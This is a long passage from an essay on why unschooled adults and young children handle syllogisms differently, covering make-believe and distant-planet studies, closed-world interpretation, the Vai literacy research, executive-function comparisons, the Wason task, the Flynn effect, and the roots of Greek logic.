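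We can separate the two cases by checking whether the same person sometimes reasons from the premises and sometimes does not. Scribner, quoted by Counihan, reports that a few unschooled people handled every problem empirically, fewer still handled every problem theoretically, and the great majority did some of each. This is much better evidence for the ability than the 2 percent figure, since most people showed it at least once. It is also hard to reconcile with Mercier's statement that fewer than a third of participants gave theoretic justifications. His figure is probably the share of answers rather than people, like Scribner's 22.3 percent for the Kpelle villagers.

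Mercier has a good account of why people might refuse the task. Outside school, hardly anyone makes up facts to draw conclusions from them, and a person who accepts a groundless statement from a stranger risks looking gullible. He points out that part of Lévy-Bruhl's evidence for a "prelogical" mind came from missionaries whose listeners would not take the Gospels on trust. One missionary's listeners asked how a reasonable being could worship a God that nobody can see. Mercier adds that the Kpelle used hypothetical arguments skilfully in court, and that groups of them had no difficulty with syllogisms that individuals failed to solve. The court cases are better evidence of ability than the group results, because a group needs only one member who can solve the problem.

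Unfamiliarity with test questions is a less likely reason for holding back. Haan cites a study in which an experimenter read illiterate adults a short story and then asked what was in it. They sometimes forgot, but they understood what she wanted even though she plainly knew the answer already. Asking people to go by the words was not enough either. In Luria's figures for fifteen illiterate peasants, which Counihan reprints, two solved the unfamiliar problems at once and four more solved them by relying on "your words". The other nine did not solve them, so if they had the ability, they needed a better reason to use it.

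### Bangas, merds and a distant planet

Make-believe offers such a reason, because nobody looks gullible for going along with a story. Hawkins, Pea, Glick and Scribner (1984), in *Merds That Laugh Don't Like Mushrooms*, tested this on 40 children aged four and five at private schools in Manhattan. Each child heard 24 short problems. Eight were about invented creatures. In one of these, children heard that bangas are purple animals and that purple animals always sneeze at people, and were asked whether bangas sneeze at people. Another eight had premises that agreed with what children know, such as that rabbits never bite. The last eight had premises that contradicted it. In one, children heard that everything that can fly has wheels and were asked whether birds have wheels. The experimenter told every child to pretend that everything in the stories was true.

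The researchers randomly assigned the children to four groups, which heard the same problems in different orders. The table shows the average number of correct answers out of eight. Guessing would produce about four.

| Which problems came first | Invented creatures | Contrary to knowledge | In line with knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented creatures | 7.5 | 1.6 | 7.4 |
| Contrary to knowledge | 4.4 | 0.7 | 7.2 |
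| In line with knowledge | 5.7 | 0.5 | 7.8 |
| Mixed order | 5.7 | 1.3 | 7.5 |

Children who began with problems about invented creatures, such as bangas and merds, reasoned almost perfectly about them. The other groups did no better than chance on the same problems. They tried to use what they knew about the world even where it could not help them, apparently because the earlier questions had taught them to do so. Children who began with problems that contradicted what they knew did worst on the invented creatures, and Hawkins and colleagues suspect that these children had started looking for tricks.

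Because the children were randomly assigned to groups, those who did well cannot have been a self-selected set of good reasoners. This answers the objection to Scribner's figures, at least for preschoolers. Hawkins and colleagues also repeated her analysis and found that 112 of the 115 answers with a theoretic justification were correct, compared with 365 of the 685 with an empiric one. The 112 is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers counted a justification as theoretic only if it used the premises validly, which leaves little room for a wrong answer.

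The children's success was also limited. Even the group that began with invented creatures got an average of only 1.6 of the 8 contradictory problems right, despite being told to pretend. Only one child in the study reasoned from the premises on most problems of every kind. When children in the other groups cited the premises of an invented problem, it was usually one of two that made practical sense. In one of these, godes have skinny legs and animals with skinny legs can't dance.

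In *Reality or Fantasy*, Dias and Harris studied the problems that the Manhattan children had failed. In three experiments with premises that contradicted what children knew, their subjects did significantly better when the experimenter presented the premises as make-believe play than when she simply stated them. So children can reason from a premise they know to be false, although telling them to pretend may not be enough to make them do it.

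Children at a private school in Manhattan, or at any school, might already have picked up the habit from teachers. In *Logical reasoning and fantasy contexts*, Dias, Roazzi and colleagues (2005) therefore gave valid arguments with "if" to three groups of five-year-olds: middle-class schoolchildren in England, middle-class schoolchildren in Brazil, and poor Brazilian children who had never been to school. According to the subtitle, the fantasy setting eliminated the differences between children with and without schooling.

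Adults are the harder test because Luria's and Scribner's results were about adults. In *Reasoning From Unfamiliar Premises*, Maria Dias, Antonio Roazzi and Paul Harris tested unschooled, illiterate adults and adults with limited schooling in Recife, Brazil. Some problems had a premise about something unknown to them, and others had a premise that contradicted their everyday experience. With only a minimal prompt, both groups answered from experience, as villagers had in earlier studies. When the experimenters explicitly asked them to think of the premises as describing a distant planet, both groups reasoned accurately and justified their conclusions from the premises.

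This is the best single piece of evidence that unschooled adults did not lack the ability. A remark about a planet doesn't teach anyone how to draw an inference, so people who reasoned accurately after hearing it must already have been able to. The experimenters also decided when to mention the planet, whereas participants in Scribner's studies decided for themselves whether to accept the premises. The prompt probably worked because no one can be an expert on a distant planet. A villager who says that bears on Novaya Zemlya are white is making a claim about the real world that someone might hold against him, but he runs no such risk when talking about an imaginary place.

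### A short training among the Himba

If people have an ability but don't see that it applies, a brief explanation should be enough for them to use it. Boissin, Josserand and colleagues (2024) tried this with the Himba, a non-industrial people of Namibia, in *Debiasing thinking among non-WEIRD reasoners*. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, and describes the societies that most participants in psychology studies come from.

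The researchers used base-rate problems, in which a stereotype and a proportion suggest different answers. For example, a person picked at random from a gathering of 995 herders and 5 schoolteachers loves books. Is this person more likely to be a herder or a teacher? The love of books suggests a teacher, but there are 199 times as many herders, so the person is more likely to be a herder unless teachers are over 199 times as likely as herders to love books. People everywhere tend to follow the stereotype. The training briefly explains the logic behind the correct answer.

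After the training, most of the Himba participants overcame the bias. The researchers take this as support for a performance account, on which people have the logical knowledge but don't know that it is relevant. But schooling and living environment increased the benefit somewhat, so they conclude that competence matters too, because people who have learned more get more out of the training.

Schooling could also increase the gain because the training is itself a lesson, in which a stranger explains a rule and the learner applies it to the next example. People who have been to school have practised learning this way, whatever they know about proportions. We therefore can't tell from the result whether school improved their logical reasoning or made them better pupils.

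Western samples respond to this training too. *Debiasing System 1* (Boissin, Caparos and colleagues, 2022) found that it changes people's first intuitions, rather than only helping them correct a bad intuition by thinking harder. Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues (2024) found the same with native French speakers, most of whom solved the problems immediately after training without deliberating. *A 21st century cognitive portrait of the Himba* compared Himba and French participants and found very similar distributions of scores overall on a set of measures that included cognitive reflection, the tendency to question a tempting first answer. None of this is about syllogisms, though. Base-rate problems are about what is probable, and their premises are simple facts that people have little reason to dispute. The Himba result makes it more plausible that low scores elsewhere reflect a failure to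 see which knowledge is relevant, but it doesn't test whether people will reason from a premise they doubt.

### Byrne's library and the closed world

The studies discussed so far assume that villagers and experimenters understood the premises in the same way and differed only over whether to accept them. Keith Stenning, who studies the psychology of reasoning, questions that assumption, as do the logician Michiel van Lambalgen and his doctoral student Marian Counihan. They think people must work out what a sentence means before they can draw inferences from it, and that the experimenter's intended meaning is seldom the natural one.

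Their argument draws on an experiment with educated subjects that Ruth Byrne published in 1989. She gave people the premises "If she has an essay to write, she will study late in the library" and "She has an essay to write". Nearly everyone concluded that she would study late in the library. Byrne gave other subjects a third premise, "If the library stays open, she will study late in the library", and well under half of them drew the conclusion. Psychologists call this the suppression effect.

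By textbook logic, that is an error, because adding a premise can't make a valid argument invalid. So the educated subjects had apparently stopped making one of the simplest inferences, from "if p then q" and "p" to "q".

Stenning and van Lambalgen instead read the everyday conditional as "if p and nothing abnormal, then q". In symbols, with *ab* for "something abnormal is the case", this is p ∧ ¬ab → q. A person who says that she will study late if she has an essay does not mean that she will do so in an earthquake. With only the original two premises, the listener reasons like this:

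1. If she has an essay and nothing abnormal is the case, she will study late in the library.
2. She has an essay.
3. No one has mentioned anything abnormal, so assume that nothing abnormal is the case.
4. So she will study late in the library.

The third step is closed-world reasoning, which means assuming that nothing relevant is true beyond what has been mentioned. Travellers reason this way when a timetable lists no train at three in the morning and they conclude that there isn't one. They would drop this provisional conclusion if they saw a notice about a night service.

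The premise about opening hours changes the third step. Everyone knows that a closed library would keep her out, so the listener now counts "the library is closed" as something abnormal. Nobody has said whether the library is open, so the listener can't assume that nothing abnormal is the case, and can't draw the conclusion. The subjects have reinterpreted the first premise without abandoning any rule of inference.

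Byrne also tried a different extra premise, "If she has a textbook to read, she will study late in the library", and with this one nearly everybody still drew the conclusion. The closed-world account explains why. Having no textbook is not an obstacle to someone who has an essay to write, so it adds nothing to the list of abnormal things. The same account covers what people say when they hear that she has no essay to write:

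| Premises about the library | What the listener takes to bring her there | She has an essay | She has no essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The essay rule only | An essay | She will study late | She won't |
| Essay rule and textbook rule | An essay or a textbook | She will study late | Can't tell |
| Essay rule and opening-hours rule | An essay and an open library | Can't tell | She won't |

In standard logic, nothing follows in any row from her having no essay to write. But the last column shows that many of Byrne's subjects concluded she would not be in the library, and that hardly any did once they had heard about the textbook.

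In the problem about Mr Smith, the premise "All Kpelle men are rice farmers" is false if taken literally, since a Kpelle shopkeeper would be an exception. A sensible listener will hear it as "If a man is Kpelle and nothing about him is abnormal, he is a rice farmer." Since Mr Smith is not a rice farmer, either he is not Kpelle or something about him is abnormal, and the listener would have to know something about him to tell which. On this reading, "I do not know the man in person" is the correct answer. A student also assumes that the experimenter has mentioned everything that matters, so there are no exceptions and Mr Smith isn't Kpelle. The villager doesn't assume this about a man who may well exist.

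The villager's reply is also closed-world reasoning. He said that if he knew Mr Smith he could answer, and that he could not because he did not know him. By textbook standards this is the same fallacy as concluding that a student without an essay will not be in the library. But it is quite reasonable if nobody has mentioned any way of finding out about Mr Smith other than meeting him. Counihan concludes that "refusal" is a poor name for answers like this one, because the villager had thought about the premises and had a good reason not to give a definite answer.

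She also objects to Scribner's sorting of reasons into empiric and theoretic, because some answers are both. Khamrak, an illiterate man of forty whom Luria interviewed, first said he had never seen the bears of the far north. Later he said that, judging from the place, they should be white, and added that the interviewer had told him there was a lot of snow there. He had used both the interviewer's information and his own sense that animals suit their surroundings.

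### "If" and "all" in Hamburg, South Africa

An ingenious reader can find a sensible interpretation for almost any answer, which weakens an account like this. Such an account is more convincing if it also explains why people find some problems harder than others, and Counihan applied it to a difference she had found between problems with "if" and problems with "all". In *‘if p then q’ . . . and all that* (2008), she argues that sentences with "all" make poor starting points for reasoning because speakers mostly use them about a set of things they have already settled on. "All the children are asleep", for example, is about children the listener knows of. To reason from "All bears in the far north are white", a villager has to accept a statement about animals he has never met. Speakers already use some sentences with "if" to invite the listener to suppose something, which would explain why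 the people she interviewed did better with "if".

She interviewed 29 people in Hamburg, a small town on the coast of South Africa's Eastern Cape. Most were beaders or embroiderers in a local art project. Six had no education, thirteen had four to ten years of it and had left school more than ten years before, and ten had finished high school within the last twenty years. Each interview took about half an hour and was in Xhosa, with a translator from the town whom most of them knew.

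The problems with "if" produced the most correct answers. Counihan notes that Cole's team had found the same among the Kpelle, in tests that also used "and" and "or". The wording therefore seems to matter in two quite different places, and the earlier explanations give no reason to expect this. But Counihan worked out her explanation after the interviews, so they can't also test it, and they included only six people without schooling. In the Kpelle tests, non-literate adults gave correct justifications for only 24 percent of their conclusions from "if", compared with 58 percent for "and". People may have found problems with "if" easier to answer but not easier to reason about, although Cole's team did not say what counted as a correct justification.

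The planet experiments also fit the interpretation account. Nobody knows of any exceptions on an imaginary planet, so a listener can treat what the experimenter says as complete. Mercier would say that the planet setting made people willing to accept the premises, and Stenning and van Lambalgen could say that it helped people see how to interpret them. These explanations may overlap, because accepting a premise "for the sake of argument" partly means agreeing that the speaker has left nothing out.

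### The case for a missing ability

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget held that children's first deductions are elementary, later ones rest on facts they have observed, and only the last are purely logical. He wrote in the 1920s that a necessary deduction must be formal, by which he meant that the conclusion follows from the premises alone, whatever the facts are. By that definition, the villagers' answers belong to the middle stage. Psychologists who follow Piaget still argue that illiterate adults in traditional societies did not understand syllogisms and never reached the last stage because nothing in their lives required it.

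Critics of Cole and Scribner complain that they first confirmed Luria's findings and then explained them away. An elder who says he cannot answer because he was not there has not shown that he can reason formally, and to say that he might have done so if he had cared to assumes what needs to be proved. The critics can also point out that the results were much the same in several parts of the world, and that unwillingness doesn't explain why people couldn't repeat two sentences.

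Haan supplies some of the best evidence for their side, although he set out to show the opposite. He interviewed more than twenty illiterate adults, recruited through a literacy course in the Netherlands, and gave them a series of problems that were progressively harder to misunderstand. He expected that at some point nearly everyone would start giving the textbook answer, and that he could then identify the cause of the trouble from the change he had just made. Most of the changes helped only slightly, and none of his hypotheses held up.

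One of Haan's tasks needed hardly any words. He showed people three identical red boxes, each with a ping-pong ball inside, and closed them. Then he turned the tray around so that the lid hid the boxes, brought one back and asked what was in it. Anyone who remembers that every red box held a ball can work out the answer. Only 70 percent of the answers were correct, and this was the best result on any of the tasks. The next best was 40 percent, on a task about daughters. Some people also contradicted themselves. Haan eventually conjectured that illiterate people sometimes do not combine two pieces of information to infer a third that neither contains alone.

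Seventy percent is low for such a simple question. Distrust of a stranger's statements or a different reading of "all" cannot explain it, because the task contained no statements. But conjurors also show people boxes, turn them out of sight and ask what is in one of them, so some people may have suspected a trick, as the Manhattan children seem to have done. If they did, the task measured their trust in Haan as well as their reasoning. The inference from all the members of a group to one of them is so basic that Haan doubts anyone could survive without it.

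The strong Piagetian claim is hard to maintain after the make-believe studies. Piaget thought formal deduction developed slowly and appeared late, yet four-year-olds deduced correctly from premises about imaginary creatures called merds, and adults who had never been to school did so after an experimenter mentioned another planet. A follower of Piaget could reply that these people were reporting what was true in a story without seeing that the conclusion must follow from the premises. That may be right about the preschoolers, but it is less convincing for the adults in Recife, who cited the premises as their reasons, as schooled people do.

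When students failed the card problem about the D and the 3, Peter Wason wondered whether even intelligent people fully reach Piaget's last stage by adolescence. If university students don't fully reach it, the stage is a poor way to distinguish them from the villagers.

A weaker version of the claim survives. Someone who can reason from premises inside a story that another person has set up may not recognise unaided that a question calls for such reasoning. Hawkins and colleagues thought that their preschoolers could reason this way but did not yet control when to do it. Similarly, unschooled adults in Liberia, Mexico and Brazil could reason from a stranger's premises, but mostly did so only when the setting made it clear that their own knowledge did not count. Vai people gave more theoretic reasons when the syllogisms came after an hour of defining words and judging grammar, so talking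 about language had a little of the effect that schooling has.

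## Is it schooling, literacy or training in logic that changes how people reason?

People who go to school learn to read, but they also spend years answering an adult's questions, accepting the terms of exercises and applying one method to many problems. Afterwards they are more likely than their neighbours to find paid work in a town. Any of these experiences might teach a person to answer from the premises alone, and the early studies could not separate their effects because the same people had usually had all of them. In *Rethinking the Goody Myth*, Cole and Cole (2006) describe Luria's main contrast as one between non-literate herders and literate workers on the new collective farms, so the people who could read also had a new kind of job.

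Psychologists in the 1960s often credited writing with changing how people reason. In Senegal, Patricia Greenfield asked Wolof children to group pictures or objects and explain their choices. Schoolchildren tended to answer in sentences, such as "these are red", while unschooled children just said "red". Greenfield argued that writing trains people to think abstractly because writers have to spell out what they mean, while speakers can rely on the surrounding situation to make themselves understood. But her schoolchildren differed from the unschooled children in much more than reading. Scribner and Cole (1978), in *Literacy without Schooling*, object that none of the studies behind such claims had tested literacy separately from school. To do that, they needed adults who could read but had never gone to school.

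### Three scripts among the Vai

They found them among the Vai, a farming people of northwestern Liberia who invented their own script about 150 years before the study. Each of its roughly 200 characters stands for a syllable. Scribner and Cole (1978), in *Unpackaging literacy*, estimated that 30 percent of adult Vai men could read at least one of three scripts:

| Script | How people learned it | What they mostly used it for |
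|---|---|---|
| Vai | From a friend or relative, in two weeks to two months | Letters, accounts, lists of funeral gifts |
| Arabic | By reciting the Qur'an in groups around a fire, twice a day | Prayer and religious practice |
| English | In government and mission schools, mostly outside Vai country | Official business |

Men who read the Vai script grew the same rice and lived in the same villages as people who could not read. These men should have answered like people who had been to school if reading changes how people reason, and like their non-literate neighbours if something else about school is responsible.

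Scribner and Cole gave questionnaires and tests to more than 700 adults. The tests included sorting and verbal reasoning tasks like those that had led other psychologists to credit writing. People with more years of schooling did better, but readers of the Vai script did not differ significantly from people who could not read at all. In *From context to text*, Kurvers (2017), a Dutch researcher on adult literacy, gives these figures for the first set of syllogisms:

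| Group | Answers based on the premises |
|---|---|
| Non-literate | 27% |
| Literate in the Vai script | 29% |
| Literate through school | 50% |

Knowing the Vai script was associated with a gain of 2 percentage points, and schooling with a gain of 23. *The Psychology of Literacy*, Scribner and Cole's full account from 1981, adds that literacy in Arabic made no difference either, and that schooling was the only part of people's background that improved their results on these problems. However, half of the schooled group's answers still did not rest on the premises.

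However, the differences between the groups disappeared in a later round of syllogisms with unfamiliar content, such as the premise that all stones on the moon are blue. Villagers may stop relying on their experience when they have none that applies, as people in Brazil did when they heard about a distant planet. But Kurvers used the same premise with immigrants in the Netherlands and found one of her largest gaps between readers and non-readers. One non-literate person told her that the stones must be black because it is very hot there, and another said that there are no stones on the moon. Unfamiliar content alone was evidently not enough to close the gap. Some of the Vai had spent an hour discussing words and grammar before their syllogisms, which may have helped them.

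### Does writing create logic?

In *The Consequences of Literacy* (1963), the anthropologist Jack Goody and the literary critic Ian Watt argued that people in societies without writing pass on their traditions in conversation and, without noticing, drop or alter whatever no longer fits the present. Once people write things down, they can compare an old statement with a new one and see that the two conflict. Goody and Watt thought that alphabetic writing first became widespread in Greece in the sixth and fifth centuries BC, and that it encouraged the sceptical and analytic habits from which formal logic and history, as distinct from myth, emerged.

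In an essay she wrote as a graduate student in 1968 (published after her death by the Laboratory of Comparative Human Cognition, 1992), Scribner called literacy "a pivotal mechanism in cognitive growth" but admitted that no experiment had yet tested the idea directly. When she and Cole ran such a test, the results went against the idea.

Scribner and Cole did find that literacy in the Vai script improved some skills, which were closely related to what people used the script for. For example, Vai men wrote a lot of letters. Scribner and Cole taught people a simple racing game and then asked them to explain it to someone who didn't know it, both in person and in a dictated letter. Men who could read the script gave much more information than those who could not. The readers also nearly always began by saying what sort of game it was, just as a Vai letter begins by stating its purpose.

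The Vai script has no spaces between words and doesn't mark tone, even though a word's meaning depends on its tone. Readers therefore try out strings of syllables aloud until they make sense. Advanced readers of the script understood recorded sentences broken up into syllables better than anyone else did, but they had no advantage when similar sentences were broken up into whole words. Learning the script had trained people to put syllables together and to write clear letters, and neither skill helps with syllogisms.

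This is strong evidence against the view that learning to read is enough to make an individual reason formally. It is weaker evidence against Goody and Watt, who thought the kind of writing mattered. They were writing about alphabets, and the Vai script is a syllabary. In *Literacy in Traditional Societies*, a 1968 volume that reprints their essay, they call the older scripts too clumsy to spread literacy widely, since even simplified Assyrian cuneiform had about 600 signs. But that objection hardly applies to a script that people learned in two months.

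What people read probably matters more than the number of signs in their script. Of the Vai readers whom Scribner and Cole interviewed, 78 percent had never exchanged letters with a stranger. People rarely passed their texts around, and the researchers seldom came across Vai writing that examined ideas or argued for a conclusion. Most of those who learned the Arabic script recited the Qur'an without understanding its language. Neither group had much practice in judging what follows from an unknown author's words. Scribner and Cole accept that critical analysis of texts might improve some kinds of reasoning about language, but doubt that learning the same texts by rote would.

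Goody wrote in 1968 that he was describing "necessary rather than sufficient causes". The Vai study shows that writing is not sufficient. It also shows that people can reason from premises without being able to read, since more than a quarter of non-literate people's answers were based on the premises. But a society might need writing before anyone in it can work out a theory of valid argument, and tests on Vai farmers can't settle that.

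Kurvers's work suggests that schooled readers might learn something Vai readers did not, which is to consider a sentence separately from whether it is true. She tested 25 adults who could not read and 24 readers with about four years of primary school, all of whom spoke Berber, Somali or Turkish. The non-readers based 19 percent of their answers to syllogisms on the premises, and the readers 67 percent. She also tested their awareness of language by asking, for example, whether someone could write down the sentence "A baby is very old". One non-reader said no, because a baby is not old, and so judged whether the sentence was true instead of whether someone could write it.

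Across Kurvers's whole sample, which included kindergarten children, scores on these language tests predicted answers to syllogisms better than reading ability did (the correlations were 0.77 and 0.59, where 1 is a perfect match). This is plausible, because reasoning from a doubtful premise requires considering what a sentence says separately from whether it is true. But all her readers had been to school, so her study, like Luria's, cannot separate the effects of literacy from those of schooling. Among the Vai, literacy without school brought only small gains on some language tests, and people who did well on one such test were no more likely to do well on another. The awareness that Kurvers measured may therefore come more from teachers' exercises than from reading itself.

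### Schools without cities

The Vai study separated reading from schooling, but it could not separate schooling from modern life, because Vai students usually left home to attend English schools and hoped to find a place in the modern economy. *The cultural construction of "executive function"* (Kroupin, Davis and colleagues, 2025) came closer to doing so. It compared British children with three rural groups. Two came from closely related peoples in the Kunene region, on the border of Namibia and Angola, and only one of these had schools, which were good. The third group, the Tsimane of Bolivia, had poor schools, mainly because teachers and pupils often shared no language.

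Executive function is the psychologists' name for the abilities that people use to control their attention and behaviour, such as holding information in mind, resisting an impulse and switching between rules. Psychologists usually assume that it develops in much the same way everywhere. Kroupin and colleagues used five common tests of it:

- In the card-sorting test, the child sorts cards by one feature, such as colour, and then has to re-sort them by another, such as shape.
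- In the hand game, which Luria devised, the child has to make a fist when the experimenter shows an open palm, and the reverse.
- In the fluency test, the child names as many animals or other members of a category as possible in two minutes.
- In the forward span test, the child repeats a list of unrelated words.
- In the backward span test, the child repeats such a list in reverse order.

British children nearly always switch rules in the card-sorting test by the age of five. The last column of this table shows how many children over ten were still sorting by the old rule after the experimenter had asked them to change:

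| Group | Children tested | Schooling | Over-tens who did not switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 76 | Good | None |
| Kunene, schooled | 70 | Good | 1 of 41 |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | 73 | Limited | 6 of 31 |
| Kunene, unschooled | 64 | None | 7 of 20 |

The results for backward span were similar. All the British children and 91 percent of the schooled Kunene children could reverse at least two words. Half of the Tsimane children could not, even after up to four explanations with examples. Unschooled Kunene children did much worse than schooled ones.

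On the other tests, school alone made less difference. In the fluency test, after allowing for age and sex, schooled Kunene children named about 13 fewer items than British children, while the three rural groups were within about two items of one another. In the forward span test, 27 of the 76 British children recalled more than four words, compared with 7 of the 207 children in the three rural groups. In the hand game, schooled Kunene children did better than unschooled ones but worse than British children.

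Joseph Henrich, whose laboratory at Harvard oversaw the study, says in the Harvard Gazette's *Taking a second look at executive function* that the comparison suggests "it's really about schooling". The results for card sorting and backward span fit that explanation, but those for fluency and forward span don't, because children with good schools in a rural region scored much like children with none. Something else about growing up in an industrial country must matter for those tests, possibly the children's vocabulary. Kunene children were not assigned to school at random, and the paper is more cautious than Henrich, saying that further work still has to confirm that schooling causes any of the differences.

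Low scores may also reflect unfamiliar testing customs. *Principles for Adapting Assessments of Executive Function across Cultural Contexts* (Jukes, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes preschool children in rural Pakistan who sat motionless when a puppet gave them instructions, which made their scores meaningless. Kroupin and colleagues checked that children could follow the instructions, and at least 90 percent of each group passed on every test except backward span. But a child can understand a request to re-sort some cards and still see no point in doing it. This explanation is less convincing for the word lists, because children who were willing to repeat four words had no obvious reason not to repeat a fifth.

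None of these tests involves drawing a conclusion from premises, so the study does not show that school teaches deduction or that unschooled children reason badly. Nor does it show that they lack self-control. Ten-year-olds in rural Kunene look after livestock and younger siblings, and Kroupin and colleagues mention other research in which mostly unschooled adults beat schooled Westerners at a less arbitrary test of flexible thinking. The study is relevant to syllogisms because in both kinds of task people have to follow an arbitrary rule or accept an arbitrary statement just because an experimenter says so. If school makes children generally more willing to do this, it could raise their scores on syllogisms without teaching them any logic.

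Kroupin and colleagues point out a difference between the two kinds of task. Unschooled adults solved syllogisms once they were told to imagine a distant planet, but many children still could not say a list backwards after repeated explanations. School may therefore make some existing abilities easier to use and build up others through practice.

### Four cards and a semester of logic

University students have had years of such practice and still make mistakes when testing a simple rule. The best-known demonstration is Peter Wason's task, which uses four cards showing D, K, 3 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the subject has to turn over only the cards needed to test the rule that every D has a 3 on its other side.

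The rule has the form "if p, then q", and only one combination breaks it, which is p without q. Here that means a D with some number other than 3. A card is worth turning over only if it might have that combination:

| Visible side | Could it be a D without a 3? | Turn it over? |
|---|---|---|
| D | Yes, if the number is not 3 | Yes |
| K | No, because it has no D | No |
| 3 | No, because it has a 3 | No |
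| 7 | Yes, if the letter is D | Yes |

About nine people in ten get this wrong, mostly by choosing D alone, or D and 3. People who turn over the 3 are looking for a card that fits the rule, but finding a K there would not break the rule, because it does not say that only D cards have a 3. These subjects are willing to reason about a pointless rule, which Luria's villagers refused to do, but they have trouble seeing what would make the rule false.

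Cheng, Holyoak, Nisbett and Oliver (1986), in *Pragmatic versus Syntactic Approaches to Training Deductive Reasoning*, tested 53 American students on problems of this kind at the beginning and end of an introductory logic course, which included about 40 hours of teaching and covered "if … then" statements. The students' errors fell by only about 3 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

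In other experiments, Cheng and colleagues found that a short lesson on the formal rule helped only when combined with worked examples of card problems, and that the examples didn't help alone. A short lesson about obligations, in which doing one thing requires you to do another, also helped. They concluded that people mostly reason with rules for familiar kinds of situation, such as permissions and duties, and that students of formal logic often can't connect its rules with problems that look different from those in their textbook.

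Scribner and Cole had reached a similar conclusion about the Vai, whose skill at letter writing extended to explaining a game but not much further. They compared it with an old argument in education. In 1901 the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed that what people learn in one task carries over to another only if the tasks share specific elements. Their opponents believed that hard subjects strengthen the mind in general. The logic students' results support Thorndike and Woodworth, although the card task may not be a fair test of a logic course. People doing the task choose which evidence to look for, whereas logic students mostly practise deriving conclusions, so a student might get much better at proofs without choosing the right cards.

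### A year of mathematics

Attridge and Inglis (2013), in *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills*, followed students in England who had finished compulsory schooling and chosen to study either mathematics or English literature. They asked both groups to judge inferences directly at the beginning and end of the year. Nobody taught the mathematics students the logic of "if", but their conditional reasoning changed more than that of the literature students.

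The change was not quite towards textbook logic. Given "if p then q", there are four inferences that a person might accept:

| Second premise | Proposed conclusion | Textbook logic | The reading that mathematics students moved towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | q | Accept | Accept |
| not p | not q | Reject | Reject |
| q | p | Reject | Reject |
| not q | not p | Accept | Reject |

Psychologists call the reading in the last column the "defective conditional". Someone who reads "if p then q" this way regards cases in which p is false as irrelevant to it. Such a person sees immediately that "q" doesn't establish "p", but doesn't see what follows from "not q", because the rule seems not to apply. People also need the step in the last row to see that they should turn over the 7 in the card task.

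This is still an improvement, since the mathematics students became better at rejecting two common fallacies. The ability also differs from the one that divided villagers from schoolchildren. Both the mathematics and the literature students were already used to reasoning from premises they had no reason to believe, and over the extra year the mathematics students' judgement about what follows from such premises changed. The students had chosen their own subjects, however, so those who chose mathematics might have improved faster anyway. Testing both groups at the start allows for differences in their starting level, but not in how quickly they learn.

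### Flynn's scientific spectacles

If schooling changes how individuals reason, a century of increased schooling might have changed whole populations. The political scientist James Flynn made this case from IQ scores, which rose by about three points per decade in the United States during much of the twentieth century. In *What Is Intelligence?* (2007), he reported that between 1947 and 2002 American children gained about 24 points on a test that asks what two things have in common, but only two or three on arithmetic and general knowledge.

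Flynn proposed that people had put on "scientific spectacles" as modern schools and jobs taught them the habits of classifying things and taking hypothetical questions seriously. He suggested that an American in 1900, asked what dogs and rabbits have in common, might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, while a modern child would say that both are mammals. He used Luria's interviews to illustrate how people reasoned without those habits. On this view, much of the rise in IQ reflects the spread of these habits, and earlier generations were not stupid.

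A main objection to Flynn's proposal comes from the psychologist Richard Lynn, who reported in *What Has Caused the Flynn Effect?* (2009) that scores on tests of infants' development had risen at about the same rate as older children's IQ scores. Infants don't reason hypothetically and have not been to school, so Lynn argued that better nutrition was the main cause. Nutrition may well explain part of the rise, but it does not easily explain why children gained so much more on some tests than on others, the pattern Flynn's proposal was meant to explain.

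Another difficulty is that Flynn treats classification, visual pattern-solving and hypothetical reasoning as parts of one change, though his evidence comes mostly from tests of the first two. Kurvers's results suggest that classification and hypothetical reasoning are only loosely connected. Among her adults, 55 percent of the non-readers' answers to sorting problems used categories, compared with 77 percent of the readers', a much smaller gap than for syllogisms. Across her whole sample, the correlation between the sorting and syllogism tests was only 0.26. A population could therefore become much better at saying what dogs and rabbits have in common without becoming equally willing to reason from a premise it doubts.

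## Where did explicit logic come from in Greece, India and China?

Schools can teach people to reason from doubtful premises only because someone first made a practice of it. People in Greece, India and China argued skilfully long before writers there asked which arguments are good and why. Most of the works discussed here date from between the fourth century BC and the seventh century AD. The writers disagreed about whether an argument can be good when its premises are false.

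### Debate and proof in Greece

Athenian citizens governed their city by debating and voting in an assembly, and they argued their own cases before large juries. The historian of science Geoffrey Lloyd held that this practice of debate was fundamental to the emergence of deductive proof, and Reviel Netz, a historian of Greek mathematics, built on his work. Dutilh Novaes (2020), in *Deduction in Mathematics and Dialectic in Ancient Greece*, relies on both to argue that debate in a democratic city such as Athens helped give rise to the method of deriving theorems from axioms.

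Philosophers practised a stricter kind of debate by question and answer, which they called dialectic. In Plato's dialogues, Socrates asks someone for an opinion, gets him to agree to further statements, and then shows that these conflict with the opinion. For example, a man might say that a fool can be courageous, then agree that every virtue requires wisdom and that courage is a virtue. It follows that courage requires wisdom, so he has contradicted himself. If the conclusion followed only probably, he could accept both premises and still defend his opinion, so a questioner who wants to win needs a conclusion that follows necessarily. The refutation shows that the man's opinions are inconsistent but not which of them is false, so he could keep his original opinion and decide instead that courage is not always a virtue.

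Socrates uses a similar method in geometry. In the *Meno*, he asks a slave boy who has never studied the subject to find a square with twice the area of one whose sides are two feet long:

1. The boy suggests doubling the sides to four feet. That gives an area of 16 square feet, but they need 8.
2. He tries three feet, which gives 9.
3. Socrates puts four of the original squares together to make a large one. He draws a diagonal across each, so that the four diagonals form a tilted square in the middle.
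4. Each diagonal cuts a square of 4 square feet in half. The tilted square contains four of these halves, so its area is 8.

The boy answers at every step and could object to any of them. Euclid's *Elements*, from around 300 BC, contains proofs with no second speaker, but Netz finds traces of speech in their set phrases and fixed structure. He calls Greek mathematics "at once oral and written", a description that Dutilh Novaes (2015) adopts in *A precis of the dialogical account of deduction*.

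Proofs resemble debates, so geometers plausibly learned from debaters. Geometry probably also influenced philosophical argument, since philosophers such as Plato admired it. The method did not need democracy to survive, since tradition places Euclid in Alexandria, under a king.

### Aristotle's syllogistic

Aristotle spent about twenty years at Plato's Academy, and his *Topics* is a handbook for debates by question and answer. In the *Prior Analytics* he asked more generally what follows from what, regardless of who is speaking. He defined a syllogism as an argument in which certain things are stated and something different necessarily follows from them.

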